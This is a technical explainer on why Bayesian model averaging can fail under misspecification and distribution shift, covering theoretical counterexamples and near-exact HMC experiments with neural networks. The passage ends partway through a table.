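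One could enlarge the class again to contain both continuations, so that no setting is wrongly excluded. But the two candidates give identical probabilities to every possible training outcome, so their likelihoods are equal and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. The forecast at $x=3$ therefore depends on how much probability the prior gave to parabolas and how much to tangents.

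## Does averaging over several wrong models help?

The parabola and the tangent fit the training data equally well, but usually one wrong model fits slightly better than the other. With enough data, BMA then gives the better-fitting model nearly all the weight, even if the other predicts far better at the test inputs.

### Two models and a thousand observations

Suppose the outcome is "yes" at every negative input and "no" at every positive one. The forecaster has two models, both wrong because they ignore the input. Model A always gives "yes" a probability of 73.1 percent, and model B always gives it 26.9 percent. The larger probability is $e$ (about 2.72) times the smaller, so A's log score is exactly one nat (the unit under natural logarithms) better than B's at each negative input and one nat worse at each positive input.

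Let the training data contain 510 negative inputs and 490 positive ones. A then leads by 20 nats, or 0.02 per observation. With equal prior weights, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=e^{1000\times 0.02}=e^{20}\approx 4.9\times 10^{8}$$

B's weight is about two in a billion, so the BMA forecast matches A's to eight decimal places. If every test input is positive, the outcome is always "no", but BMA still assigns "yes" a probability of 73.1 percent and scores one nat per prediction worse than B. If B were five nats better than A at each test input, BMA would score five nats per prediction worse than B, because the weights depend only on the training scores.

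An equal mixture of the two models gives every outcome at least half the probability that the better model gives it, so its log loss on any prediction is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, higher than the better model's. Here the mixture forecasts 50 percent everywhere, and its log loss is 0.38 nats higher than B's at positive inputs. On the training data, its average log loss is 0.693, lower than A's 0.803 and B's 0.823.

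Equal weights are not always preferable. An equal mixture of $K$ models can lose up to $\log K$ nats to the best one on *every* prediction. If one model in a hundred is good and the rest are useless, the mixture loses 4.6 nats each time, whereas BMA would soon put nearly all its weight on the good one. Equal weighting suits a short list of models that all predict reasonably well somewhere, and deep ensembles rely on their networks meeting that condition.

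The problem in the example comes from using the same weights for every input. Ordinary BMA gives the same weights to a forecaster who needs predictions at negative inputs and to one who needs them at positive inputs. A correct model would serve both equally well, but here each forecaster needs a different wrong model. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) lets the weights depend on the input, because different inputs may call for different models.

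### Selection rather than combination

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls BMA a method for "soft model selection". BMA assumes that exactly one model on the list generated all the data, and its weights express only uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, that uncertainty disappears and the weight concentrates on a single model.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles in a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a classifier that labels its own interior "o". An equal vote of the three is always right. BMA concentrates on the circle that fits the data best, so its test accuracy falls as the training set grows. Minka adds that this happens even when the classifiers' error rates are as close as 20 percent and 19.99 percent.

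In that case, the better circle needs a very large amount of data to win reliably. Whenever the circles disagree, exactly one is wrong, so no two of them ever err together. In 10,000 examples, the expected difference between the better of two circles and the other is one mistake, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 63. With an assumed noise rate of 20 percent, each extra mistake divides a circle's likelihood by four. BMA will therefore typically favour one of the two by something like $10^{38}$ to one, and which one it favours is close to a coin toss. The expected difference overtakes the chance difference only at about 40 million examples.

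The probabilities that BMA assigns to wrong models can thus be far too confident, as they were for the two equally wrong models of a fair coin. Hong and Preston (2012), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, show that posterior odds reliably pick the best model with the fewest parameters when one model is a special case of the other, but not when neither is. BMA's preference for fewer parameters grows only like $\log n$, too slowly to outweigh chance differences of order $\sqrt n$ between two equally good models.

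Early experiments found this lopsided weighting in practice. Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, applied BMA to sets of if-then rules, including rules for foreign-exchange trading. In the trading task and another on learning simple concepts, BMA typically gave the same result as the single best rule, even though it averaged over every possible rule and the data were noisy and fairly scarce. Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, found that BMA had consistently higher error rates than bagging, which trains models on resampled copies of the data and gives each an equal vote.

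In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 data sets. BMA and bagging used the same ten decision trees, so only the weights differed. Average accuracy was 81.64 percent for BMA, 82.79 percent for bagging and 82.37 percent for a single tree trained on all the data. They calculate that with 100 examples, BMA gives a classifier with 95 percent accuracy 17 times the weight of one with 94 percent. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracies, it would get about two trillion times the weight.

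That average makes BMA look worse than it usually was. About 70 percent of the gap between BMA and bagging comes from two data sets. On one of them, BMA scored 31 percent and bagging scored 60. On 42 of the 50 data sets, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other. Putting nearly all the weight on one model does little harm when the models are similar or one of them is good enough. These tests also did not include a shift in the inputs.

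If a correct model is on the list, selecting it is the right thing to do. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, finds that BMA is then never worse than stacking and often better, subject to a condition on the noise. Stacking chooses the weights by cross-validation. For other cases, Minka suggests running BMA over *combinations* of the models. When Monteith and colleagues did this with the same trees, average accuracy rose to 83.93 percent. In the example with A and B, BMA would select their equal mixture if it were added to the list as a third model, because the mixture beats A by 110 nats on the training data. But if 90 percent of the training inputs had been negative, A would have beaten the mixture by 0.28 nats per observation, and BMA would have selected A again.

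### A guarantee that needs no correct model

BMA does have one guarantee that holds however wrong the models are. Give model $k$ a prior weight $w_k$, and let BMA forecast a sequence of outcomes one at a time, updating the weights after each. Write $D_{i-1}$ for the data before outcome $i$. BMA's forecast for that outcome is a ratio:

$$p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{i-1})=\frac{\sum_k w_k\prod_{t\le i}p_k(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_k w_k\prod_{t\le i-1}p_k(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

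When we multiply the forecasts together, each numerator cancels the next denominator. Only the last numerator remains, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{i-1})=\sum_k w_k\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_k(y_i\mid x_i)\ \ge\ w_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_j(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives, for every model $j$,

$$\text{BMA's total log loss}\ \le\ \text{model } j\text{'s total log loss}+\log\frac{1}{w_j}$$

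The proof makes no assumption about where the data came from. The inputs may shift halfway through, or an opponent may choose every outcome after seeing the forecast. With two models and equal priors, BMA's total loss is at most 0.69 nats above the better model's. An equal mixture that never updates can exceed the better model's loss by that much on every prediction.

For continuous parameters, any single setting has zero prior probability, so the bound uses a group of near-best settings instead. If the settings whose total loss is within $c$ nats of the best have prior probability $w$, BMA's total loss exceeds the best setting's by at most $c+\log(1/w)$. In regular models with $d$ parameters, this bound usually grows like $\tfrac d2\log n$. For a straight line with unknown noise, it is roughly 10 nats over 1,000 observations, plus a constant that depends on the prior.

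However, the bound compares BMA only with other forecasters from the same class. If every model is poor at the new inputs, BMA can be just as poor and still satisfy it. The bound also requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. When training ends with A ahead by 20 nats and the inputs then turn positive, each labelled observation favours B by one nat. It therefore takes 20 of them to restore even odds:

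| Labelled positive inputs seen | Posterior weight of B | BMA's probability for the correct answer, "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 26.9% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 26.9% |
| 15 | 0.007 | 27.2% |
| 18 | 0.12 | 32.4% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 22 | 0.88 | 67.6% |
| 25 | 0.993 | 72.8% |

The forecast hardly changes for the first 15 labels or so, although every observation is evidence against A. If we treat the posterior at the end of training as a new prior, the bound implies that BMA's total loss after the shift exceeds B's by at most 20 nats. More training data slows the recovery. With 10,000 training observations in the same proportions, A would lead by 200 nats, and it would take 200 labels for the weights to shift from A to B.

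A forecaster who never learns the outcomes, as often happens once a system is in use, doesn't get this protection, because the weights stay fixed after training. After 1,000 positive inputs, BMA's total log loss is 1,000 nats higher than B's, and the equal mixture's is 380 nats higher.

### Trouble without any shift

The cumulative bound covers only log loss. BMA can perform poorly on accuracy or squared error even when the training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

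*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, constructs a classification problem where BMA's error rate stays well above that of the best classifier on the list, no matter how much data there is. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method.) A fair coin decides each label. The list contains infinitely many classifiers, each of which outputs the value of its own binary feature of the input. In one version, a single good classifier errs 20 percent of the time and all the others err 35 percent of the time. On the 70 percent of examples that are "hard", each bad classifier is right or wrong at random, independently of the rest. On the other 30 percent, the bad classifiers are all correct.

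Out of 1,000 examples, about 700 are hard, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability $2^{-700}$. The list is infinite, so one of the first $2^{700}$ or so classifiers probably has a perfect record. The prior gives the $k$-th classifier a weight of roughly $1/k$, which lowers this lucky classifier's log score by about 700 bits. (A bit is the unit of log score under base-2 logarithms, equal to 0.69 nats.) The good classifier's 200 mistakes lower its log likelihood by 722 bits, so the lucky one has the higher posterior probability, ignoring smaller terms. The lucky classifier will soon start making mistakes too, but by then another one further down the list will have a perfect record, and the lead over the good classifier grows in proportion to the sample size.

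Grünwald and Langford prove that both the single most probable classifier and the full Bayesian average fail in this way. The gap between BMA's error rate and the best classifier's is largest when the best classifier errs 20 percent of the time, and BMA's error rate can then be as high as about 36 percent. The gap also depends on the prior. With prior weights that fall like $1/k^2$, their argument gives no gap at 20 percent, but if the best classifier errs 1 percent of the time, BMA can still err about 2 percent of the time.

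Their result is also an exception to the rule that the posterior settles on the pseudo-true parameter. The good classifier, with its correct error rate of 20 percent, has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, yet its posterior probability shrinks toward zero even if its prior probability was close to one. The probability model is wrong because it assumes that a classifier's chance of error is the same at every input. If the list were finite, BMA would eventually find the good classifier. Even with the infinite list, the data are sufficient to find it, since a simple rule that adds a complexity penalty to each classifier's error rate does so.

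The cumulative bound still holds here, but it still allows a high error rate. Whenever BMA predicts the wrong label, its loss is at least one bit, because it gave the right label a probability of at most one half. Grünwald and Langford use this to show that BMA's long-run error rate can't exceed the entropy, in bits, of the best classifier's error rate. If the best classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, the limit for BMA is 72 percent.

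The construction is artificial, and Grünwald later looked for the same problem in ordinary regression. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated outcomes equal to 0.1 times the sum of four input variables, plus Gaussian noise. BMA averaged over linear models that used between 0 and 50 variables, or between 0 and 100 in a second set of runs. In the correct-model experiments, the noise variance was 1/40 at every point. In the wrong-model experiments, about half the points, chosen by coin toss, were "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero, and the noise variance at the remaining points was 1/20. The average noise variance was therefore the same, but it now depended on the input, which none of the models allowed for.

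Easy points can make BMA predict worse, even though they lie exactly on the true regression function. Averaged over 30 runs, BMA did very well when the model was correct, with either 50 or 100 variables. With uneven noise, it put its weight on models with far too many variables, predicted badly in squared error and underestimated its errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, which had to be larger with 100 variables than with 50. In a related example with polynomials, BMA overfitted 100 points, about half of them easy, but performed very well when trained only on the others. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried a uniform prior over the number of variables in some experiments, and the results were indistinguishable.

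All this happened even though the class contained a model with the right four variables, the right coefficients and the right average variance. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that BMA's forecasts had a *better* log score than this best single model, because an average of many models can behave unlike any of them. A likely mechanism is that models with extra variables fit the training points more closely and so have lower noise estimates. At the easy points, where every variable is zero, uncertainty about the coefficients has no effect and the forecast is sharp. At other points, that uncertainty widens the forecast. The average can therefore imitate noise that varies from point to point, which no single model in the class can do, but its regression line is worse.

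Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause similar trouble. Their simulations suggest that BMA would never recover with infinitely many variables, but they give no proof. Their remedy, SafeBayes, gives the likelihood less weight relative to the prior.

### The average model's loss and the average prediction's loss

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why a posterior can miss the best average even when log loss is the forecaster's only concern. Suppose the forecaster averages models using some distribution $\rho$ over their parameters. Because the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

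$$\underbrace{-\log\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\rho(\theta)\,d\theta}_{\text{loss of the averaged prediction}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\int-\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\rho(\theta)\,d\theta}_{\text{average of the models' losses}}$$

The forecaster's loss is the one on the left. The posterior minimises the average log loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and this criterion involves only the loss on the right. Masegosa shows that the criterion is, up to constants, an upper bound on the averaged model's expected loss on new data from the same source. The gap between the two sides is the benefit of averaging models that disagree, which the criterion doesn't take into account.

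With plenty of data, the penalty becomes negligible compared with the average of the models' losses. This average is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on the best single model minimises it. That choice also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction only if no mixture has a lower loss than the best single model. This is true if that model is correct, because its divergence from the truth is already zero, but it may not be true if that model is only the best of several wrong models.

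In the example with A and B, putting weight $w$ on A makes the weighted average of the two models' training losses $0.803\,w+0.823\,(1-w)$, which is smallest at $w=1$. The loss of the averaged prediction reaches its minimum of 0.693 at $w=0.52$. BMA converges to $w=1$, where its loss is 0.11 nats per observation higher than that minimum, even though the inputs have not shifted. Masegosa illustrates the same effect with a linear regression that assumes less noise than the data contain. The posterior concentrates on the best line, so its forecasts are too narrow. An alternative distribution keeps a spread of intercepts, which makes the averaged forecast wide enough.

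SafeBayes is designed to make the posterior concentrate near the best single model, whereas Masegosa blames that concentration for poor predictions. The two approaches have different goals. Someone who wants a good regression line, or a reliable estimate of its squared error, needs the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that standard BMA is fine for log loss in their experiments. Getting the best averaged forecast may require keeping weight on several wrong models, even when the data clearly favour one of them.

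Masegosa's analysis assumes that test data come from the same source as the training data, so the resulting weights also depend on the training inputs. With $w=0.52$, the forecast at positive inputs gives "no" a probability of 49 percent and scores 0.40 nats worse than B, while BMA scores one nat worse. If 90 percent of the training inputs had been negative, the best weight for the training data would have been $w=1$, and Masegosa's method would also have scored one nat worse than B.

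## How did near-exact neural-network posteriors perform on shifted data?

Before 2021, most researchers who tested neural networks on shifted data used approximations to BMA that took little compute. These often beat a single trained network, so a more accurate posterior seemed likely to do better still. In two 2021 studies, researchers sampled network posteriors almost exactly. The resulting averages did very well on images like the training images but often did badly on altered ones.

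### What the approximations had suggested

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several approximate methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities each. On both datasets, deep ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate under shift. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original at medium and high intensities, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

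Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, was the least accurate method on ordinary handwritten digits, but its probability forecasts were by far the best on heavily rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues chose methods that scale to large datasets and did not include HMC.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues later explained why such results made people expect near-exact BMA to be robust. Many approximate methods average over parameter settings, which makes them more Bayesian than MAP, and they tended to beat MAP under shift. HMC is also very accurate on ordinary test data, and methods that are more accurate there tend to be more accurate on related shifted data.

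### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10 as training data. HMC produces each sample by simulating a trajectory in many small steps, then accepting or rejecting the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of the steps. Each step requires a gradient over the whole training set. With their settings, a trajectory had 70,248 steps and took about an hour on 512 TPU devices, Google's processors for machine learning. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each device held the same number.

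They ran three chains from different random starts, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, for a total of 720. The whole run took more than 60 million epochs, or passes through the training data. One ordinarily trained network took 500 epochs, and a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000.

They also replaced ResNet-20's usual batch normalisation with a form of normalisation that treats each image separately. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images processed with it, so the likelihood is no longer a simple product over images. For a similar reason, they did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images.

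HMC had the best accuracy and log score of all the methods compared when the test data came from the same source as the training data. This held for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews. Its poor results under shift are therefore probably not due to the sampler failing to find good networks.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

The corrupted test set, CIFAR-10-C, applies distortions such as noise, blur and pixelation to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. The table gives results from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, with accuracy on corrupted images averaged over all distortions and intensities. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is ordinary training. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each SGD step, so that the weight settings it passes through roughly follow the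 posterior. It needs much less computation than HMC because each step uses a small batch of data, but it lacks HMC's correction for step error.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Agreement with HMC on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 | 86.0% (between chains) |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 | 79.3% |
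| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 | 78.0% |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% | 11.2 | 79.0% |
| The same with cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 | 80.9% |
| The same with cyclical and rescaled steps | 87.5% | 73.4% | 14.0 | 79.7% |

HMC has the highest accuracy on clean images, six points above a single network trained with SGD, but the lowest average accuracy on corrupted ones. The 0.1-point difference from the single network on corrupted images means little, since the standard deviations over three runs are 0.9 points for HMC and 1.8 for SGD. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues report that the single network did better at high corruption intensities.

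HMC trailed the averaging methods that use less compute by much more than the variation between runs. It scored six points below the deep ensemble and eight below SGLD. This gap is the hardest part of the result to reconcile with the earlier expectation, because these methods all average over many parameter settings too, and several are explicitly designed to approximate the posterior that HMC samples.

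### Did the closest imitations do worst?

The last column of the table gives a measure of how closely each method reproduced HMC. For $n$ test images, agreement is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_y p_{\text{HMC}}(y\mid x_i)=\arg\max_y p_{\text{method}}(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

Agreement is the share of images on which the method and HMC rank the same class first, whether or not that class is correct. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also compared each HMC chain with the average of the other two and found 94 percent agreement on clean images and 86 percent on corrupted ones. These figures are a practical ceiling for the other methods.

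They observe that the two most elaborate variants of SGLD imitated HMC better but were less robust, and suggest that a more faithful posterior can reduce robustness. The results support this only loosely. The rank correlation between agreement with HMC and accuracy on corrupted images is −0.8 among the four SGLD variants, a very small sample, and about 0.2 across all seven alternatives to HMC. The single SGD network agreed with HMC least often and was also the least accurate of the seven. On clean images, the variant with rescaled steps agreed with HMC less often than plain SGLD.

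Agreement with HMC on corrupted images also depends partly on accuracy. SGLD was about eight points more accurate than HMC on these images, so the two had to disagree on at least about 8 percent of them. Any method that avoids HMC's errors lowers its agreement score by doing so.

The measure is more useful as a warning about methods that use less compute than HMC. None of them reached 81 percent agreement with HMC on corrupted images, and when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues examined each distortion separately, plain SGLD behaved more like a deep ensemble than like HMC. Good results from SGLD or variational inference under shift are therefore weak evidence about exact BMA.

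### Smaller networks and other kinds of shift

The follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues opens with a severe case from the same ResNet-20 experiments. HMC was more than five points more accurate than MAP on clean images. At the strongest level of pixelation, with the images still recognisable, HMC classified 44 percent correctly and MAP 69 percent.

To test more kinds of shift, they used two smaller networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image. For each posterior, they ran one HMC chain and kept 90 samples. They compared the results with MAP and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

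For the fully connected network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they report these accuracies:

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
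| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

All three methods are nearly perfect on unaltered digits, so the differences would not have shown up on an ordinary test set. The largest gaps between MAP and HMC are 27 points for noise and 28 points for brightness. The gaps are much smaller on blurred or rescaled digits, and MAP and HMC are about equal on digits with the stripe. Variational inference beat both on three of the altered sets.

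The results were similar for the convolutional network on altered digits, where deep ensembles consistently beat HMC. When the images were foggy or had changed brightness, a posterior with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 percent. HMC was most competitive on digits that were sheared, rescaled, rotated or moved.

The convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern as ResNet-20. HMC beat both MAP and the ensemble on clean images but did worse than MAP on all four kinds of noise that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried. They attribute HMC's worse performance on noisy images to weights that the training images leave unconstrained.

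They also tested two domain shifts. In the first, they trained networks on MNIST and tested them on photographs of house numbers, cropped and converted to greyscale. With the convolutional network, HMC was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP and the ensemble. With the fully connected network, all the methods performed about equally.

The second domain shift went from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another collection of natural photographs that shares nine of its ten classes. HMC beat MAP but did much worse than the deep ensemble. HMC also beat MAP in a separate test with a misleading cue in the training images. So whether near-exact BMA beats a single trained network depends heavily on the kind of shift. Deep ensembles beat HMC more consistently than MAP did.

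Changing the prior only partly fixed the problem. On MNIST, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several families of priors with a range of widths. With a Student-t prior, which allows more very large weights than a Gaussian, HMC matched or beat MAP on digits that were moved, rotated or otherwise reshaped. Under Gaussian noise, fog and changed brightness, HMC still did poorly with every family they tried.

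### Do cold posteriors help?

A cold posterior is sharper, so it behaves more like MAP. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had argued in 2020 that neural networks need cold posteriors even without shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced much of that effect to data augmentation. They reran Wenzel's less compute-intensive sampler on ResNet-20 and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.1. Accuracy on clean images rose from 85.5 to 89.6 percent with augmentation but fell from 84.3 to 80.8 percent without it.

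Cooling the posterior first looked promising under shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and added Gaussian noise to the test digits. At a noise level of 3, a network trained with SGD classified close to 60 percent of the digits correctly, while a typical single sample from the ordinary posterior classified only about 20 percent correctly. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 made HMC about as robust as SGD. Changing the width of the prior at a temperature of 1 did not close the gap. They expected cooling to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, but did not test this.

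Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a cold posterior, with a temperature of 0.01, on the small convolutional network. Accuracy improved on noisy images, but the gain across all corruptions was marginal, and accuracy on clean images fell substantially. On MNIST, the cold posterior again helped with some kinds of noise, but it hurt performance on the brightness and stripe corruptions and did not improve the average by much.

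The CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature because the researchers chose the best-performing prior separately for each posterior, with a variance of 1/3 for the cold one and 1/100 for the ordinary one. Cooling appears to help mainly with noise.

### How far to trust the HMC results

Nobody can verify that a finite HMC run has come close enough to the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked their chains with $\hat R$, which compares the variation across chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means that the chains cover the same range. About 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Some individual weights had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were exploring different regions of parameter space. That need not matter for BMA if networks from those regions make the same predictions.

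Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues computed these figures on clean test images, however. Agreement between chains was eight points lower on corrupted images, which are the subject of the dispute. Some of that drop is expected, because more predictions on corrupted images are close calls. The researchers acknowledge that all the chains could have missed a region that holds most of the posterior probability.

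Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who advocate sampling for neural networks in *Position*, distrust both kinds of check. They consider diagnostics on weights uninformative, because different weights can produce the same function, and warn that diagnostics on predictions can make chains look more alike than they are. They also regard the 2021 study's small number of long chains as a computational limitation and favour many parallel chains. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had found only a slight benefit from using two or three chains instead of one with the same total compute, but that result is weak evidence about the benefit of dozens.

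Drawing more samples did not fix HMC's poor accuracy on shifted data, at least for the small networks. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues drew up to 1,200 samples for the fully connected MNIST network. Accuracy under changed brightness was 22.3 percent with 100 samples and 23.4 percent with 1,200. With the stripe, it rose from 34.8 to 38.0 percent, compared with 34.1 for MAP. Sampling error therefore affects some of the smaller comparisons but cannot account for a gap of 28 points. This test would not detect a chain that never reaches an important region of the posterior, although HMC also did poorly on shifted data with other architectures and datasets.

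The lack of data augmentation may matter more in practice. Designers of image classifiers routinely use augmentation, and in the cooling experiment it reversed the effect of temperature. It could also change how HMC compares with MAP under shift, which neither 2021 study tested. Including augmentation is difficult partly for a conceptual reason. Randomly altered copies are not new independent observations, and it is not obvious how to count them when applying Bayes' rule.

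The size of the networks is another limit. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues expect their analysis to apply to deeper models, because ResNet-20 and the small convolutional network were both most vulnerable to noise and blur. This similarity is reasonable evidence that the analysis extends from a few layers to 20, but much weaker evidence about models thousands of times larger.

### Evidence from 2026

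Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, studied natural shifts rather than artificial distortions of the data. They trained two networks to recognise wakefulness and two sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice, and tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on five other groups of animals, including narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. Their main measure, macro F1, is the average of the three states' scores, each of which combines missed and false detections. A perfect score is 100.

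The table shows some of their results, with the scores under shift averaged over the five groups. U-Sleep and CNN-GRU are the two networks. MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around each of ten separately trained networks and averages samples from all of them.

| Method | U-Sleep, ordinary mice | U-Sleep, shifted groups | CNN-GRU, ordinary mice | CNN-GRU, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
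| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 77.4 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

Averaging helped more under shift than on ordinary mice, and methods that combined separately trained networks did best overall. The gain is fairly clear for U-Sleep, where the ensemble and MultiSWAG both score above MAP's 95 percent interval under shift (71.6 to 80.4). It is less clear for CNN-GRU, where MAP's interval reaches 80.3 and includes every other method's score. Spindle, an existing sleep-scoring program that is not one of the Bayesian methods, scored 79.6 on the shifted groups, about the same as the best CNN-GRU result.

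These results are consistent with those of Ovadia and colleagues and with those of the low-compute methods in the 2021 comparison. They neither confirm nor contradict the finding about near-exact posteriors, because Sørensen and colleagues did not run HMC. They also started their SGLD chains from the MAP solution.

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point. They collect results for networks far larger than ResNet-20, including a convolutional network with 73 million weights. In another result, a sampler reached 91 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with a network of 11.2 million weights, compared with 90 percent for a deep ensemble. But their summary contains no accuracy figures for shifted inputs, so it does not overturn the 2021 finding either.

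The newer samplers are also less exact than HMC in some respects. Sommer and Rügamer recommend dropping the accept-or-reject correction in large networks, arguing that poor starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than dropping it does. They also recommend starting chains from trained networks, and note that in high dimensions a chain's path stays local. In directions that the training data don't constrain, the weights could therefore stay close to the trained network's for a long time and preserve some of its robustness. High accuracy on corrupted images would then be poor evidence that the exact posterior is robust. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had already suggested that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted data, it may be because they approximate the posterior badly.

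## Why can averaging lose to a single trained network?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace much of HMC's poor performance under shift to weights that have no effect on any training prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights towards zero, but the posterior leaves them as spread out as under the prior, so every network in the average has random values for them. These random values harm predictions only when a shifted input makes the weights affect the output.

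### Pixels that are always black

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, and many pixels near the border are black, with intensity zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, each first-layer neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a non-linear function, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With $x^i$ for the intensity of pixel $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for its weight in neuron $j$, the output is

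$$z_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Big)$$

Lemma 1 of Izmailov and colleagues assumes that pixel $i$ is zero in every training image and that the prior makes $w_{ij}$ independent of all the other parameters, $W_{\text{rest}}$. The posterior then splits in the same way, and the factor for $w_{ij}$ is still the prior:

$$p(W\mid D)=p(W_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\;p(w_{ij})$$

In every training image, $x^i w_{ij}$ is zero whatever the weight, so the likelihood depends only on $W_{\text{rest}}$. The posterior is therefore proportional to $p(D\mid W_{\text{rest}})\,p(W_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{ij})$. Normalizing keeps the factor for $w_{ij}$ separate, so this weight's posterior equals its prior however many training images there are. The weight stays uncertain, like the slope of a line when every training input is at $x=0.5$.

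The MAP solution maximises the same product. Each factor can be maximised separately, so $w_{ij}$ goes to the peak of its prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. The pixel therefore has no effect on a MAP network's output, even if it is nonzero at test time. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted first-layer weights as images, the MAP network's weights had a clear structure and were near zero around the border, while those of a posterior sample looked like random noise.

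### From random weights to wrong predictions

Suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov and colleagues used for MNIST with a Gaussian prior. If a test image has intensity 1 at all of these pixels, they add the sum of 100 independent draws from the prior to each neuron's input. This sum has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, which rises to 3 if the intensity is 3.

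Let $h$ be the input that the neuron would have received from a clean image, and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable $Z$ and $\varphi$ for its density, the neuron's average output over the sampled networks is

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(h+sZ)\big]=h\,\Phi(h/s)+s\,\varphi(h/s)$$

The table compares a neuron that should be off ($h=-1$) with one that should be on ($h=1$). The MAP network always gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

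| Intensity of the border pixels | Average output, $h=-1$ | Average output, $h=1$ | Share of sampled networks in which each neuron is wrongly on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
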